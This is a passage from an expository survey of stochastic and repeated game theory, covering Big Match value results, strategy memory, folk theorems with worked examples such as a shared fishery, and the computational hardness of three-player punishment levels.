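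For any ε the row player picks, there is a strategy and an N that work against every opponent. According to Mertens and Neyman, Monash independently announced a weaker result in 1979, in which N could depend on the opponent's strategy. A player with only that weaker guarantee can't tell in advance how long a game has to be for the guarantee to hold.

The proof generalises the balance in Blackwell and Ferguson's strategy. At each step, the row player plays the strategy that is optimal in the current state for some small discount rate, then adjusts the rate. Blackwell and Ferguson's strategy already does this, since stopping with probability 1/(k + 1)² is optimal in the Big Match at discount rate r = 1/(k(k + 2)). A higher balance lowers this rate, which makes the row player more patient.

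In Renault's version of the general proof, the row player keeps a running total. After each step, the player adds the payoff just received plus a small bonus of 4ε, then subtracts the level of the new state at the current rate. The higher the total, the lower the next rate. The total can't fall below its starting value, so the rate can't rise above where it started.

As in Shapley's proof, optimal play at rate r keeps r × payoff today + (1 − r) × level tomorrow at or above today's level on average. If today's payoff is below the level, tomorrow's level must be higher on average. If today's payoff is above it, the state may get worse, but the running total goes up. Adjusting the rate also changes the levels, but Bewley and Kohlberg's expansion shows that these changes are small enough for the bonus to cover. Renault combines these effects in one quantity, the current level minus a small correction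 that shrinks with the rate, and shows that it rises by at least 2εr per step on average.

That quantity is bounded, so the row player can expect to spend only a limited number of steps at the highest rate. At all other steps, the running total measures exactly how far the payoffs are ahead of or behind the levels. Since the total never falls below its starting value, the average payoff can't stay much below the average level, and the average level can't fall much below v(z). With Renault's constants, the player ends up within 8ε of v(z) in every long enough game.

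### The floor for patient players

In a general-sum game, the theorem applies to each player's auxiliary zero-sum game. Patient players therefore have a floor in every state, and it is the limit of their discounted floors. In a two-player game, the opponent can also hold a player to within ε of it. Flesch and Solan (2022), in *Equilibrium in Two-Player Stochastic Games with Shift-Invariant Payoffs*, draw on a theorem of Donald Martin to equate the security level and the punishment level for a much wider class: every bounded, Borel-measurable payoff that depends on the whole infinite course of play. (Borel-measurability is a mild technical condition.)

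The guarantee applies to averages that start at the first step. A row player in the Big Match who has built up a large balance will hardly ever stop, so the opponent can then play a long run of Lefts at little risk. The row player's average over that stretch is close to 0. Earlier Rights offset this in the average from the first step, but not in an average taken only over the late stretch. *General limit value in zero-sum stochastic games* (2014) proves that no strategy in the Big Match secures the row player nearly 1/2 over every sufficiently long stretch, wherever it begins.

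Neyman (2026), in *The Big Match under translation-invariant charges*, considers ways of averaging an infinite stream of payoffs whose result doesn't change when the stream shifts by one step. Some of these averages put all their weight on increasingly long blocks of steps, so rare that their share of all steps tends to zero. Neyman constructs one under which the row player can't guarantee any positive amount, although the opponent has no strategy that holds the row player below 1/2. The security level and the punishment level then differ even with two players. Averages of this kind fall outside the class that Flesch and Solan consider. For each number from 0 to 1/2, some shift-invariant average makes that number the most the row player can guarantee. The ordinary guarantee still holds for every average under which receiving payoffs earlier is never worse, which is a natural condition for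 most players.

### How much a player has to remember

With discounting, a player can guarantee the security level by looking only at the current state. Attia and Oliu-Barton note that without discounting, the existence of the value depends on the players observing the payoffs during play. In the Big Match, a row player who sees only that play hasn't stopped can't keep a running balance of past payoffs and can guarantee only 0.

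Keeping the balance takes memory, because it can reach K + n after n steps. Mertens and Neyman's running total also needs a number of memory states that grows in proportion to n. For games with one live state, Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Koucký (2016), in *The Big Match in Small Space*, found near-optimal strategies that need a number of bits growing only like log log n. For all finite stochastic games, Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman (2025), in *Stochastic Games with Limited Public Memory*, reduced the number of memory states to one that grows like log n. Their player keeps a rough count on a scale where each value is a fixed multiple of the one before. The count moves up or down only occasionally, at random, so that its expected change matches that of an exact count.

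In the Big Match, a player with only a clock or only a finite memory can guarantee nothing. Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman, in *The Big Match with a clock and a bit of memory*, showed that the two together are enough, although the clock is itself a counter without an upper limit. The player must also keep the memory secret, because any strategy with finitely many memory states is worthless there if the opponent can see the memory, even with a clock. It remains open whether a clock and a finite private memory are enough in every stochastic game.

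The memory is needed because the opponent can adapt. Against an opponent restricted to stationary strategies, the row player in the Big Match can toss a coin before the first step, stopping at once on heads and never on tails. If the opponent plays Left with probability y, this yields y/2 + (1 − y)/2 = 1/2. *Playing against a stationary opponent* (2025) gives the opponent one more action and finds that a two-state automaton still secures the value against any stationary strategy, but a strategy that depends only on the step number can no longer guarantee a payoff close to it.

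### Securing the level again after every history

A strategy's guarantee at the start of a game may not hold partway through. Suppose the row player in the Big Match starts with K = 49 and the opponent plays Left 49 times in a row. With probability 0.49, the row player has stopped by then and gets 1 forever. With probability 0.51, play is still going, the balance is 0, and the row player is certain to stop on the next move. The opponent can play Right on that move and leave the row player with 0. In this second case the guarantee has fallen from 0.49 to 0, even though the players are in the same state as before and the state's security level is still 1/2.

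A subgame maxmin strategy avoids this by guaranteeing the level again after every history. In the Big Match no such strategy exists, since the row player can't guarantee exactly 1/2 even at the start. With a fixed tolerance ε, the player can always succeed by switching strategies. The player starts with a strategy that guarantees a payoff within ε/2 of the level, and switches to another such strategy whenever the remaining guarantee has dropped more than ε below the level. Each switch raises the guarantee by at least ε/2, and payoffs are bounded, so the player can expect to switch only finitely often. In the Big Match, switching means resetting the balance to a large enough K.

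The tolerance can also vary with the history, for instance so that a player accepts smaller errors when less is at stake. A suitable strategy exists if the tolerance stays above some positive number along each course of play, but may not exist if the tolerance can shrink towards 0. A player can meet every positive tolerance, however it varies, only in games with an exact subgame maxmin strategy. The Big Match has no such strategy, so some tolerances that are positive after every history are too strict for any strategy in that game.

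## Minimax punishment and the folk theorems, 1971 to 2015

Harsanyi's game has an agreement worth 2 and 2.5, in which the column player always plays Left and the row player follows a fair coin. In a single round, nothing stops the row player from ignoring the coin. If the players repeat the game, the column player can respond by playing differently from then on, and the row player may lose more later than he gained. How much he can lose depends on his floor, the lowest payoff to which the column player can hold him.

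Payoffs in this section are again on the averaged scale, so a steady 3 per step is worth 3.

### Reverting to the one-shot equilibrium

James Friedman proposed the simplest threat in 1971. The players keep to the agreement until someone deviates, and after that they play a one-shot equilibrium at every step. The threat is believable because everyone is playing a best response while punishing, so nobody gains by stopping.

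Suppose that both players in Harsanyi's game see the coin before they move. The game's only one-shot equilibrium pays the security levels, 1.5 and 1.6. When the coin calls for Bottom, the row player compares

```
following the coin:  (1 − δ) · 1 + δ · 2
playing Top:         (1 − δ) · 3 + δ · 1.5
```

Following the agreement is at least as good as deviating if 0.5δ ≥ 2(1 − δ), which means δ ≥ 0.8. The column player gains from deviating when the coin selects Top, because Right then gives her 2 instead of 1. She would lose 0.9 per step afterwards, so δ ≥ 0.53 is enough to keep her to the agreement. The agreement therefore holds for δ ≥ 0.8.

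Such gaps between the players' thresholds are common, and side payments can close them. In *Discounted Stochastic Games with Voluntary Transfers*, Goldlücke and Kranz (2015) analyze an asymmetric prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives players 1 and 2 payoffs of 4 and 2, and mutual defection gives them 0 and 1. Player 1 gets 5 by defecting alone, and player 2 gets 6. Player 1 cooperates if δ is at least 0.2, but player 2 cooperates only if δ is at least 0.8. If player 1 transfers 1.5 to player 2 at each step, both cooperate if δ is at least 0.5.

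In Harsanyi's game, reverting to the equilibrium was the harshest possible punishment, but a one-shot equilibrium usually gives players more than their security levels. Friedman's result covers only agreements that give every player more than some one-shot equilibrium does. In the symmetric game of Hargreaves Heap and Seven, the only equilibrium gives each player 5.75 and the security level is 5.5, so the threat of reverting to the equilibrium can't support an agreement that gives anyone 5.6.

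### Minimax punishment and what it costs the punisher

To support the remaining agreements, the other players have to hold a deviator to the punishment level. The original folk theorem, which game theorists knew well before anyone published it, uses this threat to show that any feasible payoffs that give each player more than the punishment level are the payoffs of some Nash equilibrium if δ is close enough to 1. The players follow the agreement, and if one of them deviates, the others minimax that player forever. The deviator gains for one step, which has weight 1 − δ, and loses in all later steps, which have total weight δ.

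The other players may not want to carry out the threat. Nash equilibrium doesn't rule this out, because nobody deviates in equilibrium and so the punishment never happens. Subgame-perfect equilibrium rules it out by requiring the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium after every history, including those in which someone has cheated.

Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, give a game that isolates the problem. Each of two players chooses C or D:

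| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| C | 1, 1 | 0, −2 |
| D | −2, 0 | −1, −1 |

Playing D holds the other player to the punishment level of 0, but the punisher loses 2 per step if the victim replies with C. Suppose an agreement is worth 0.5 to each player and uses a public coin to have both play C three times out of four and both play D otherwise. This agreement is odd, since they could always play C, but the folk theorem covers it. A player told to play D gains 1 by playing C instead.

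Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley, and separately Ariel Rubinstein, had already found credible punishments for players who don't discount. The other players punish a deviator just long enough to wipe out the gain. Anyone who fails to punish is punished for longer, anyone who fails to punish that player is punished for longer still, and so on. This scheme fails in this game when players discount. Each punishment has to be harsher than the one it enforces, but the total weight of all future steps is only δ, so lengthening a punishment eventually adds almost nothing. Fudenberg and Maskin show that each further level of punishment needs a higher δ than the last, and that the required δ approaches 1.

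Their own solution is to have both players punish each other for a limited time. After any deviation both play D for a fixed number of steps and then return to the agreement, and any deviation during this phase starts it again. For the agreement worth 0.5, one step is enough. A player who goes along with the punishment gets −1 today and 0.5 on average afterwards, which is worth

−(1 − δ) + 0.5δ = 1.5δ − 1.

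A player who plays C instead gets 0 today and faces the same punishment tomorrow, which is worth δ(1.5δ − 1). Going along with the punishment is at least as good when 1.5δ − 1 ≥ 0, that is, when δ ≥ 2/3. The same comparison applies to a player assigned D by the coin during the agreement. Players are willing to hurt themselves because refusing only postpones the return to normal play.

Fudenberg and Maskin prove that this works in every two-player game, for any feasible payoffs above the punishment levels, once δ is high enough.

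It can fail with three players. In another of their examples, each of three players picks one of two options, and all three get 1 if the choices match and 0 if they don't. Two players can hold the third to 0 by picking different options, but they also get 0, and no subgame-perfect equilibrium has a payoff below 1/4. However the three randomise, at least two of them each put probability at least 1/2 on the same option. The remaining player can pick that option and match both with probability at least 1/4. So if α is the lowest payoff in any subgame-perfect equilibrium, some player can always secure (1 − δ)/4 + δα by deviating. This can't exceed α, so α ≥ 1/4.

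Here, nobody can reward the punishers without also rewarding the deviator. Fudenberg and Maskin rule this out by assuming full dimensionality, meaning that the set of feasible payoffs has as many dimensions as there are players. The others then minimax a deviator for a limited time, after which everyone moves to a path that gives each punisher a small bonus. A punisher who shirks loses the bonus and is minimaxed next.

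If players can pay each other, they rarely have to carry out the punishment. As Goldlücke and Kranz explain, the deviator can pay a fine equal to the loss the punishment would cause, and the others punish only if the fine goes unpaid. After one step of punishment, they can let the deviator pay to avoid the rest.

### The deviation condition when the state can change

In a stochastic game a deviation also affects which state comes next. Suppose that play is in state z, that the agreement is worth wᵢ(z) to player i from there on, and that it asks the others for the actions a₋ᵢ. Player i considers an action b that the agreement doesn't allow. Today b pays uᵢ(z, b, a₋ᵢ). Tomorrow the state is z′ with probability P(z′ | z, b, a₋ᵢ), and from then on the others hold player i to vᵢ(z′), the punishment level in that state. The agreement deters b if

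wᵢ(z) ≥ (1 − δ) uᵢ(z, b, a₋ᵢ) + δ Σ P(z′ | z, b, a₋ᵢ) vᵢ(z′).

This condition must hold for every player, every state the agreement can reach and every forbidden action. If it fails anywhere, no punishment can sustain the agreement, because none can push player i below vᵢ(z′). Otherwise, minimaxing every deviator forever makes the agreement a Nash equilibrium. As before, this does not show that the punishers would carry out the punishment.

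Goldlücke and Kranz point out that the harshest available punishment in a stochastic game depends on how the player deviated, because different actions lead to different states, whereas in a repeated game it is the same for every deviation.

As δ approaches 1, today's payoff drops out of the condition, which then requires only that wᵢ(z) be at least the expected punishment level tomorrow. In a repeated game that level never changes, so any agreement above it satisfies the condition once the players are patient enough. In a stochastic game the deviation may raise tomorrow's punishment level, and the condition can then fail however patient the players are. This can happen because the punishment level in state z is calculated as if the others were already punishing, whereas a deviator moves while they are still cooperating and may reach a state that punishers would never have allowed.

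### A shared fishery

Two fishers share a stock that is either High or Low. In High, each can restrain their catch or grab:

| High | Restrain | Grab |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 3, 3; stays High | 0, 4; goes to Low |
| Grab | 4, 0; goes to Low | 1, 1; goes to Low |

In Low, a fisher gets 1 by grabbing and 0 by restraining, whatever the other does. The stock returns to High only if both restrain.

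Each fisher's floor is 1 in both states. A fisher who always grabs gets at least 1 at every step, and an opponent who always grabs prevents anything more: in High the fisher can then get at most 1, and in Low the stock never recovers. An agreement to restrain in High is worth 3, so the condition is

3 ≥ (1 − δ) · 4 + δ · 1, or δ ≥ 1/3.

Below 1/3, no threat can stop a fisher from grabbing. At 1/3 or above, the threat of permanent grabbing is enough, and it is credible because a fisher who faces permanent grabbing does best to grab too.

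The threat isn't necessary in this fishery. Suppose both fishers restrain in every state and never retaliate. A fisher who grabs in High gets 4 instead of 3 today, 0 instead of 3 tomorrow while both let the stock recover, and 3 again after that, so he gains 1 and loses 3δ. Grabbing in Low also gains 1, but it delays the recovery by a step, which again loses 3δ. Restraint is therefore an equilibrium when δ is at least 1/3, the same threshold as with the threat, and the depleted stock is the only penalty.

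In a variant of the game with one change, a lone grab in High leads to a permanent state where the grabber receives 3.5 per step and the victim 0.5, perhaps because the grabber has fenced off the best waters. Mutual grabbing still leads to Low.

The floor in High is still 1. An opponent who always grabs leaves the fisher a choice between grabbing, which pays 1 now and no more than 1 later, and restraining, which pays 0 now and 0.5 later. Mutual restraint pays three times the floor. But a lone grabber now gets

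(1 − δ) · 4 + δ · 3.5 = 4 − δ/2,

which is more than 3.5 for every δ below 1. The agreement would need δ ≥ 2.

No other agreement that starts in High does better. If one fisher is certain to grab, restraining is worth at most 0.5 to the other and grabbing at least 1, so a fisher restrains only if the other might restrain too. If both restrain with positive probability, restraint must be the better choice when the other restrains, because it is the worse choice when the other grabs. Each fisher must then expect more than 4 − δ/2 from mutual restraint, so together they would need more than 7. The fishery never yields more than 6 per step, so in every equilibrium both grab immediately in High. After that, neither gets more than 1 in any step, and since the floor guarantees 1, each gets exactly 1.

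The grabber's floor in the permanent state is 3.5, which rules out all of the many agreements that would seem possible from the payoffs and the floor in High alone.

### Dutta's theorem

The fence breaks cooperation by moving the grabber's floor for good. Dutta (1995), in *A Folk Theorem for Stochastic Games*, proved that cooperation works much as in repeated games once lasting changes of this sort are ruled out. Marlats (2015), in *A Folk theorem for stochastic games with finite horizon*, sets out his assumptions as follows:

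- The payoffs that the players can reach in the long run, with the help of a public coin, are the same from every starting state.
- Each player's long-run punishment level is the same from every starting state.
- The set of feasible payoffs has as many dimensions as there are players.

Under these assumptions, a subgame-perfect equilibrium can bring patient players as close as they like to any feasible payoffs above the punishment levels, whatever the starting state.

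The fishery without the permanent state satisfies all three assumptions. The floor is 1 in both states. Together, the fishers can always move the stock from one state to the other, so the starting state doesn't matter in the long run. Their payoffs can vary independently, since in Low one can grab while the other restrains. Adding the permanent state violates the first two assumptions.

According to Yamamoto (2014), in *Stochastic Games with Hidden States*, players can reward or punish each other flexibly through future payoffs when the feasible and individually rational payoffs do not depend on the starting state. Yamamoto extends this idea to games in which players get only noisy public information about the state. There, these payoffs must not depend on the players' initial beliefs about the state.

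Irreducibility is often easier to check than Dutta's assumptions, because checking those directly means computing long-run payoffs from every state. *The Folk Theorem for Irreducible Stochastic Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring* (Fudenberg and Yamamoto, 2009) defines a game as irreducible if no single player can prevent any state from being reached. For each player and each pair of states, there must be a path from one state to the other along which the remaining players can give every transition positive probability, whatever that player does. If the others randomise over all their actions, the target state is then reached within as many steps as there are states, with at least some fixed positive probability. The current state therefore has little influence on the distant future.

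Irreducibility guarantees that feasible payoffs and punishment levels don't depend on the starting state, but it is stronger than necessary. Even the fishery without the permanent state isn't irreducible, because a single fisher can keep the stock in Low forever by grabbing.

Dutta wrote that his result establishes "an underlying unity between stochastic and purely repeated games". That unity holds only when players are very patient and no deviation can permanently change what is feasible or what a player can secure, which excludes games with fences, extinctions, patents or conquests.

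### Sorin's game: patience without cooperation

A game with permanent states can separate players who are very patient from players who don't discount at all. Sorin (1986), in *Asymptotic Properties of a Non-Zero Sum Stochastic Game*, constructed one by giving the column player in the Big Match payoffs of her own:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 0, now and forever | 0, 2, now and forever |
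| Bottom | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Top stops the game, and the row player's floor is 1/2, as in the Big Match. The column player's floor is 2/3, which she can guarantee by playing Left with probability 2/3 at every step.

The feasible payoffs form a triangle with corners (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 2), and many of them are better for both players than (1/2, 2/3). In a repeated game, patient players could get any of these better payoffs in equilibrium. Sorin proved that in this stochastic game every equilibrium gives exactly (1/2, 2/3), for every discount factor and every fixed number of steps.

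The row player's half of the proof is short. Sorin first shows that in any equilibrium both players must randomise at the first step. Let u be the row player's best equilibrium payoff and t the probability of Left at the first step of the equilibrium that yields it. Top pays the row player t, so u = t. Bottom must pay the same, because the row player is willing to randomise. It pays 1 − t on average today, and what follows is again an equilibrium, worth at most u. Hence

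u ≤ (1 − δ)(1 − u) + δu,

which simplifies to u ≤ 1/2. The factor 1 − δ cancels, so patience makes no difference. A similar argument caps the column player at 2/3.

If the players care only about the long-run average, the equilibrium payoffs are instead all the pairs (a, 2(1 − a)) with a between 1/2 and 2/3. These run from (1/2, 1) to (2/3, 2/3) and do not include (1/2, 2/3). Each gives at least one player more than the floor and neither player less.

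The players can reach such a pair if the column player plays Left with probability a at every step and the row player uses a strategy like Blackwell and Ferguson's that becomes more likely to stop when Left's share of the plays exceeds a. Against this column player, stopping earns the row player a and continuing earns 1 − a, which is no better. If the column player changes her behaviour and play stops, the row player's strategy ensures that Left is then likely enough that she gets at most about 2(1 − a). If play goes on, Left comes up at most about a share a of the time, so she gets at most about a, which is no more than 2(1 − a) because a is at most 2/3.

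The long-run equilibria are approximate. For any ε > 0, there are strategies from which neither player can gain more than ε in any sufficiently long game. The same strategies are also approximate equilibria for every sufficiently small discount rate, by the argument about mixtures of averages that Kohlberg and Neyman use. So two patient players who ignore tiny gains can do better than the floor, for example by getting close to (0.6, 0.8), whereas players who pursue every gain get (1/2, 2/3).

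At that equilibrium the column player expects 2/3, but her strategy doesn't guarantee it. She plays Left with probability 1/2, which would earn her only 1/2 if the row player always chose Bottom. Playing Left with probability 2/3 would guarantee her 2/3.

### When players can't see each other's actions

The results so far assume that players can see cheating. Two groups independently extended Dutta's theorem to games in which players see the state and a public signal but not each other's actions. Both groups study perfect public equilibria, in which players act only on public information and their strategies form an equilibrium after every public history.

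The extra assumptions require that each player's different actions produce statistically different evidence, and that the players can tell one player's deviation from another's, so that they know whom to punish. Fudenberg and Yamamoto require the public signals to provide this evidence. *Recursive Methods in Discounted Stochastic Games* (Hörner, Sugaya and colleagues, 2009) also counts what the players can infer from how the state changes, which can be enough without any other signal.

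In their example, player 1 alone acts in state 1 and player 2 alone acts in state 2. The acting player can either take 1 and leave the other 1, or take 0 and give the other 3, and the other player doesn't see the choice. The state stays the same with probability 1/10 after the selfish action and 9/10 after the generous one. The selfish action therefore gives the acting player more today and makes the other player more likely to move next, which can only help the player who was selfish. Yet patient players can approach payoffs of 1.5 each, which they would get by always being generous, because a state that keeps changing too soon is evidence of selfishness. If both actions kept the state the same with equal probability, there would be no such evidence, and the only equilibrium payoff would be 1 each.

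### When the state changes slowly

Dutta's players become so patient that the time spent in any one state hardly matters. Pęski and Wiseman (2015), in *A folk theorem for stochastic games with infrequent state changes*, consider a different limit, in which players act more and more often while their impatience and the rate of state changes per unit of time stay fixed. For instance, firms may adjust their prices daily while a technological breakthrough comes once in several years. The discount factor per step approaches 1 here too, but the players still expect to spend a substantial part of the discounted future in the current state, so the payoffs they can achieve depend on where they start. Pęski and Wiseman don't need irreducibility and allow several permanent states.

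Timing of this kind can rescue the fishers from the fence. Suppose that a lone grab leads to the permanent state only with probability 1 − δ and otherwise leaves the stock in High. If the other fisher responds with permanent grabbing, a fisher who grabs gets

(1 − δ) · 4 + δ[(1 − δ) · 3.5 + δ · 1].

At δ = 0.99 this is about 1.05, far below the 3 that restraint yields. Restraint holds for every δ above about 0.54. The permanent state is as attractive as before, but the victim can now usually react before the grabber reaches it.

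The floor is harder to define in this setting. Pęski and Wiseman show that equilibria cannot support some feasible payoff combinations, even ones that stay above the punishment levels after every history. A punishment in one state relies partly on what happens after the state changes, and the players can only threaten continuations that they would actually carry out there. Pęski and Wiseman therefore define the floor in each state relative to the payoffs available in the other states, and look for the largest collection of payoff sets that is consistent with its own floors. If signals are sufficiently informative, there are finitely many states and the payoff sets have full dimension, this collection almost always coincides with the equilibrium payoffs in the limit.

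### When everyone knows the last step

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known last step, nobody can punish a defection at that step, so both players defect there whatever happened earlier. This removes the threat of punishment at the step before, and so on back to the start, so the players never cooperate. Marlats shows that changing states can prevent this. Her example has three states, each a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 4. Mutual defection gives each player 2 in one state, 1 in another and −2 in the third. The players cooperate for most of the game, then steer towards the state where mutual defection gives 2 and defect there until the end. If someone cheats earlier, both players end up in the state where mutual defection gives 1. The difference is enough to deter cheating, and in a long game the average payoff approaches 4.

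Her second example satisfies all of Dutta's assumptions, and each state has at least two one-shot equilibria, the usual source of rewards and punishments near the end of a repeated game. Cooperation still fails. The players would like to receive 4 and 2.5 at every step, but the row player could then gain 2 by deviating. The row player's total payoff over the rest of the game differs by at most 1 between the available equilibria, so no promise or threat can offset that gain. In long games, every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives payoffs close to 3 and 2.

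Marlats restores the theorem by adding an assumption about long finite games. The equilibrium payoffs of these games must approach some payoff combination that doesn't depend on the starting state and, for each player, another that is worse for that player. If the first combination depended on the state, players could cheat early just to influence the state in which the endgame begins.

### When the players don't know each other's patience

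Many of the punishments above depend on the discount factor δ. Punishers will randomise between actions that give them different payoffs only if later rewards exactly offset the difference, and the rewards needed depend on δ. Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games*, ask what survives if the same strategies must be optimal for every sufficiently high δ. The name refers to Blackwell's 1962 result for a single decision-maker.

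They find that players may then randomise only between actions that give them the same payoff in the current period. The difference in total payoff between two actions is a sum of terms in 1, δ, δ² and so on. If that sum is zero for a range of discount factors, every term must be zero, including the one for the current period.

This raises the floor in some games. In one example from Cavounidis and colleagues, player 2 can hold player 1 to 1/2 by mixing evenly between two actions, but one of those actions always gives player 2 a higher payoff. The harshest punishment that player 2 can carry out without exact knowledge of δ leaves player 1 with 3/4. With non-random punishments, player 1 gets 1. They prove a folk theorem for repeated games with this higher floor in place of the usual one, again assuming full dimension.

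Friedman's threat needs no adjustment, because players who randomise in a one-shot equilibrium are already indifferent between the actions they mix in the current period. The agreement in Harsanyi's game works with the same strategies for every δ from 0.8 upwards. Restraint in the original fishery also works with the same strategies for every δ from 1/3 upwards, because the punishment there is to grab.

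Uncertainty about patience rules out more equilibria when players can't see each other's actions. If each player receives only private signals, and these are independent given the actions, then in a class of games that includes the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium that survives this uncertainty is repeating the one-shot equilibrium forever.

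## Three or more players: when guarantee and punishment level differ, 2001 to 2023

The threats in the folk theorems hold a deviator to the punishment level. With two players, this level equals the security level, but with three or more it can be higher. Several players then punish the deviator, and how far they can lower the deviator's payoff depends on whether they can randomise together.

### A matching game with two floors

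Player 1 and two opponents each pick 0 or 1. Player 1 receives 0 if all three picks match and 1 otherwise:

| | Opponents both pick 0 | Opponents both pick 1 | Opponents differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 picks 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Player 1 picks 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Player 1 can guarantee 1/2 by tossing a fair coin. No strategy guarantees more, because the opponents can both pick whichever number player 1 picks at least half the time.

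Suppose the opponents both see a fair coin flip that player 1 can't see, and both pick 0 on heads and 1 on tails. Whatever player 1 does, all three picks match half the time, so the opponents hold player 1 to an expected payoff of 1/2.

Now suppose that the opponents have to randomise separately, and pick 0 with probabilities p and q. Player 1 expects 1 − pq from picking 0 and 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q) from picking 1. To keep both payoffs low, the opponents need both pq and (1 − p)(1 − q) to be large. But their product is p(1 − p) · q(1 − q), which is at most 1/16, so the smaller of them is at most 1/4. Player 1's best reply therefore earns at least 3/4. Two separate fair coins hold player 1 to exactly 3/4, as *Approximability and Parameterized Complexity of Minmax Values* (Hansen, Hansen and colleagues, 2008) shows for a class of games that includes this one. The opponents pick different numbers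 half the time, and player 1 then gets 1 whichever number it picks.

The gap grows with the number of opponents. If k opponents must all match player 1, they can still hold player 1 to 1/2 by using a shared coin, but with separate coins they can only hold player 1 to 1 − 1/2ᵏ, which is about 0.97 for five opponents.

The minimax theorem requires that the minimiser can mix any two plans. Two opponents can both pick 0 or both pick 1, but they can't play each of these pairs half the time without correlating their picks. When they pick independently, the probabilities of joint picks in the linear program for the punishment level become products such as pq, so the constraints are no longer linear.

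The security level is the same whether or not the opponents can coordinate. When they know player 1's mixed strategy, some fixed combination of their actions is worst for player 1, so they don't need to randomise. The security level always equals the punishment level for opponents who can coordinate.

So the floor under an agreement is 1/2 if the opponents can privately share randomness before they move, and 3/4 if they can't. A public coin doesn't help them, because player 1 sees it too and can reply to each outcome separately. Repeating the game doesn't help either, at least against a player 1 with unlimited computing power. Everyone sees the past moves, and given those moves, one opponent's private memory contains no information about the other's. (Both figures assume that the opponents work together against player 1 and don't bargain with each other.)

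Player 1 can guarantee only 1/2, though, because getting 3/4 takes a good reply to the opponents' mix, and player 1 has to know the mix to find that reply. Nash equilibrium assumes this knowledge, so every equilibrium with independent randomisation gives player 1 at least 3/4.

Folk theorems for several players often use the independent level even where private messages are possible. *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games* (Benso, 2025) studies players who see only their neighbours' moves and can message any subset of them. Benso proves that patient players can sustain every feasible agreement above the independent levels if removing any one player leaves the network connected. Without this condition, a player who is the only link between two groups can keep news of a deviation from spreading. But when the condition holds, the punishers could also share a secret coin toss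 through messages that bypass the deviator, so some agreements below the independent level may be sustainable too.

### Finding the independent level is NP-hard

With three players, a linear program still finds the security level, using one constraint for each combination of the opponents' actions. The independent punishment level, by contrast, can be irrational even when the game lasts one step and all its payoffs are 0 or 1. In another game from Hansen, Hansen and colleagues, player 1 bets on one of three events: both opponents pick 0, the first picks 1, or the second picks 1. A correct bet pays 1 and a wrong one pays 0. Opponents who coordinate can make each bet right a third of the time, so the security level is 1/3. Opponents who randomise independently do best by each picking 0 with probability about 0.618, which makes the independent punishment level (3 − √5)/2, about 0.382.

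Borgs, Chayes and colleagues (2008), in *The Myth of the Folk Theorem*, proved that computing the punishment level is NP-hard with three players. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check the evidence for a "yes" in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such an algorithm, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

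The proof starts from the NP-hard problem of deciding whether the nodes of a graph can be coloured with three colours so that linked nodes always have different colours. It turns the graph into a game in which two punishers each name a node and a colour, and the third player chooses one of the punishers and guesses which node that punisher named. The third player gets 1 if the guess is right or if the punishers contradict each other, either by giving one node two colours or by giving two linked nodes the same colour, and 0 otherwise.

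If a valid colouring of the n nodes exists, the punishers can agree on it in advance and each name a random node with its colour. They never contradict each other, and the third player guesses right with probability 1/n. If no valid colouring exists, the punishers sometimes contradict each other when they spread their choices almost evenly over the nodes, and are easier to guess when they favour some node. Borgs and colleagues show that the third player can then get at least 1/n + 1/(3n²). An algorithm that computed the level precisely enough to separate the two cases would therefore decide whether the graph has a valid colouring.

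The problem is difficult only because the punishers must randomize independently. If they shared a secret source of randomness, they could both name the same random node and both call it red. They would then never contradict each other, and the level would be 1/n on every graph.

Coarser approximations aren't much easier to compute. Hansen, Hansen and colleagues show that the problem is still NP-hard when the allowed error shrinks only like a small power of 1/n, where n is now the number of actions per player. For a fixed error such as 0.01, they give a quasipolynomial-time algorithm but leave open whether a polynomial-time one exists. A punisher loses little by mixing evenly over a list of actions whose length grows only like log n, so the algorithm tries every pair of such lists. Hansen, Hansen and colleagues also show how to approximate the level to any polynomial number of digits in polynomial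 time when the punished player has a fixed number of actions.

Even when the punishment level is known, the punishment strategy can be hard to find. Borgs and colleagues take any two-player game and add a third player, the kibitzer, who names one of the players and an alternative action for that player. The kibitzer gains whatever the alternative would have added to that player's payoff, and the player loses the same amount. If the alternative would have been worse, the kibitzer loses the difference and the player gains it. Everyone's punishment level is 0, but to hold the kibitzer to 0, the two players must play a Nash equilibrium of the original game, so that neither has a profitable alternative. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for finding such an equilibrium. Borgs and colleagues conclude that finding any equilibrium of a repeated three-player game, even an approximate one, is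 about as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of a one-shot game.

### A secret coin made from public moves

Halpern and colleagues accept this proof but dispute what it means for real players. Borgs and colleagues require the punishers to compute their moves in polynomial time but don't limit the deviator's computing power. If the deviator's computing power is also limited, the punishers can create a shared secret even while the deviator watches.

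The punishers set up a shared coin using public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message with a published key but only the holder of the matching secret key can read it. After a deviation, each punisher publishes a key through moves in the game, with some actions standing for 0 and the rest for 1. One punisher then picks a random number, the seed, encrypts it for each of the others, and sends it the same way. From then on, all the punishers feed the seed and the step number into a pseudorandom function, whose output looks random to anyone without the seed, and use that output as the coin. The deviator has seen every move and could in principle work out the seed, but not in any feasible time.

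The punishers can now hold the deviator to almost the security level, and a linear program finds the strategy they need. The result is a polynomial-time algorithm for finding approximate equilibria, under these assumptions:

- The number of players is fixed.
- All players run randomised polynomial-time programs and can remember earlier results.
- Only deviations that such programs can carry out count.
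- Secure public-key encryption exists.
- The players are patient enough for the key exchange to cost little.

The last condition can be hard to meet. Suppose the exchange in the matching game takes 10,000 steps, player 1 gets 1 in each of them, and the punishers then hold player 1 to 1/2. On the averaged scale, player 1 gets 1 − δ¹⁰⁰⁰⁰/2. This is below the 3/4 that the punishers can enforce immediately with separate coins only if δ is above about 0.99993.

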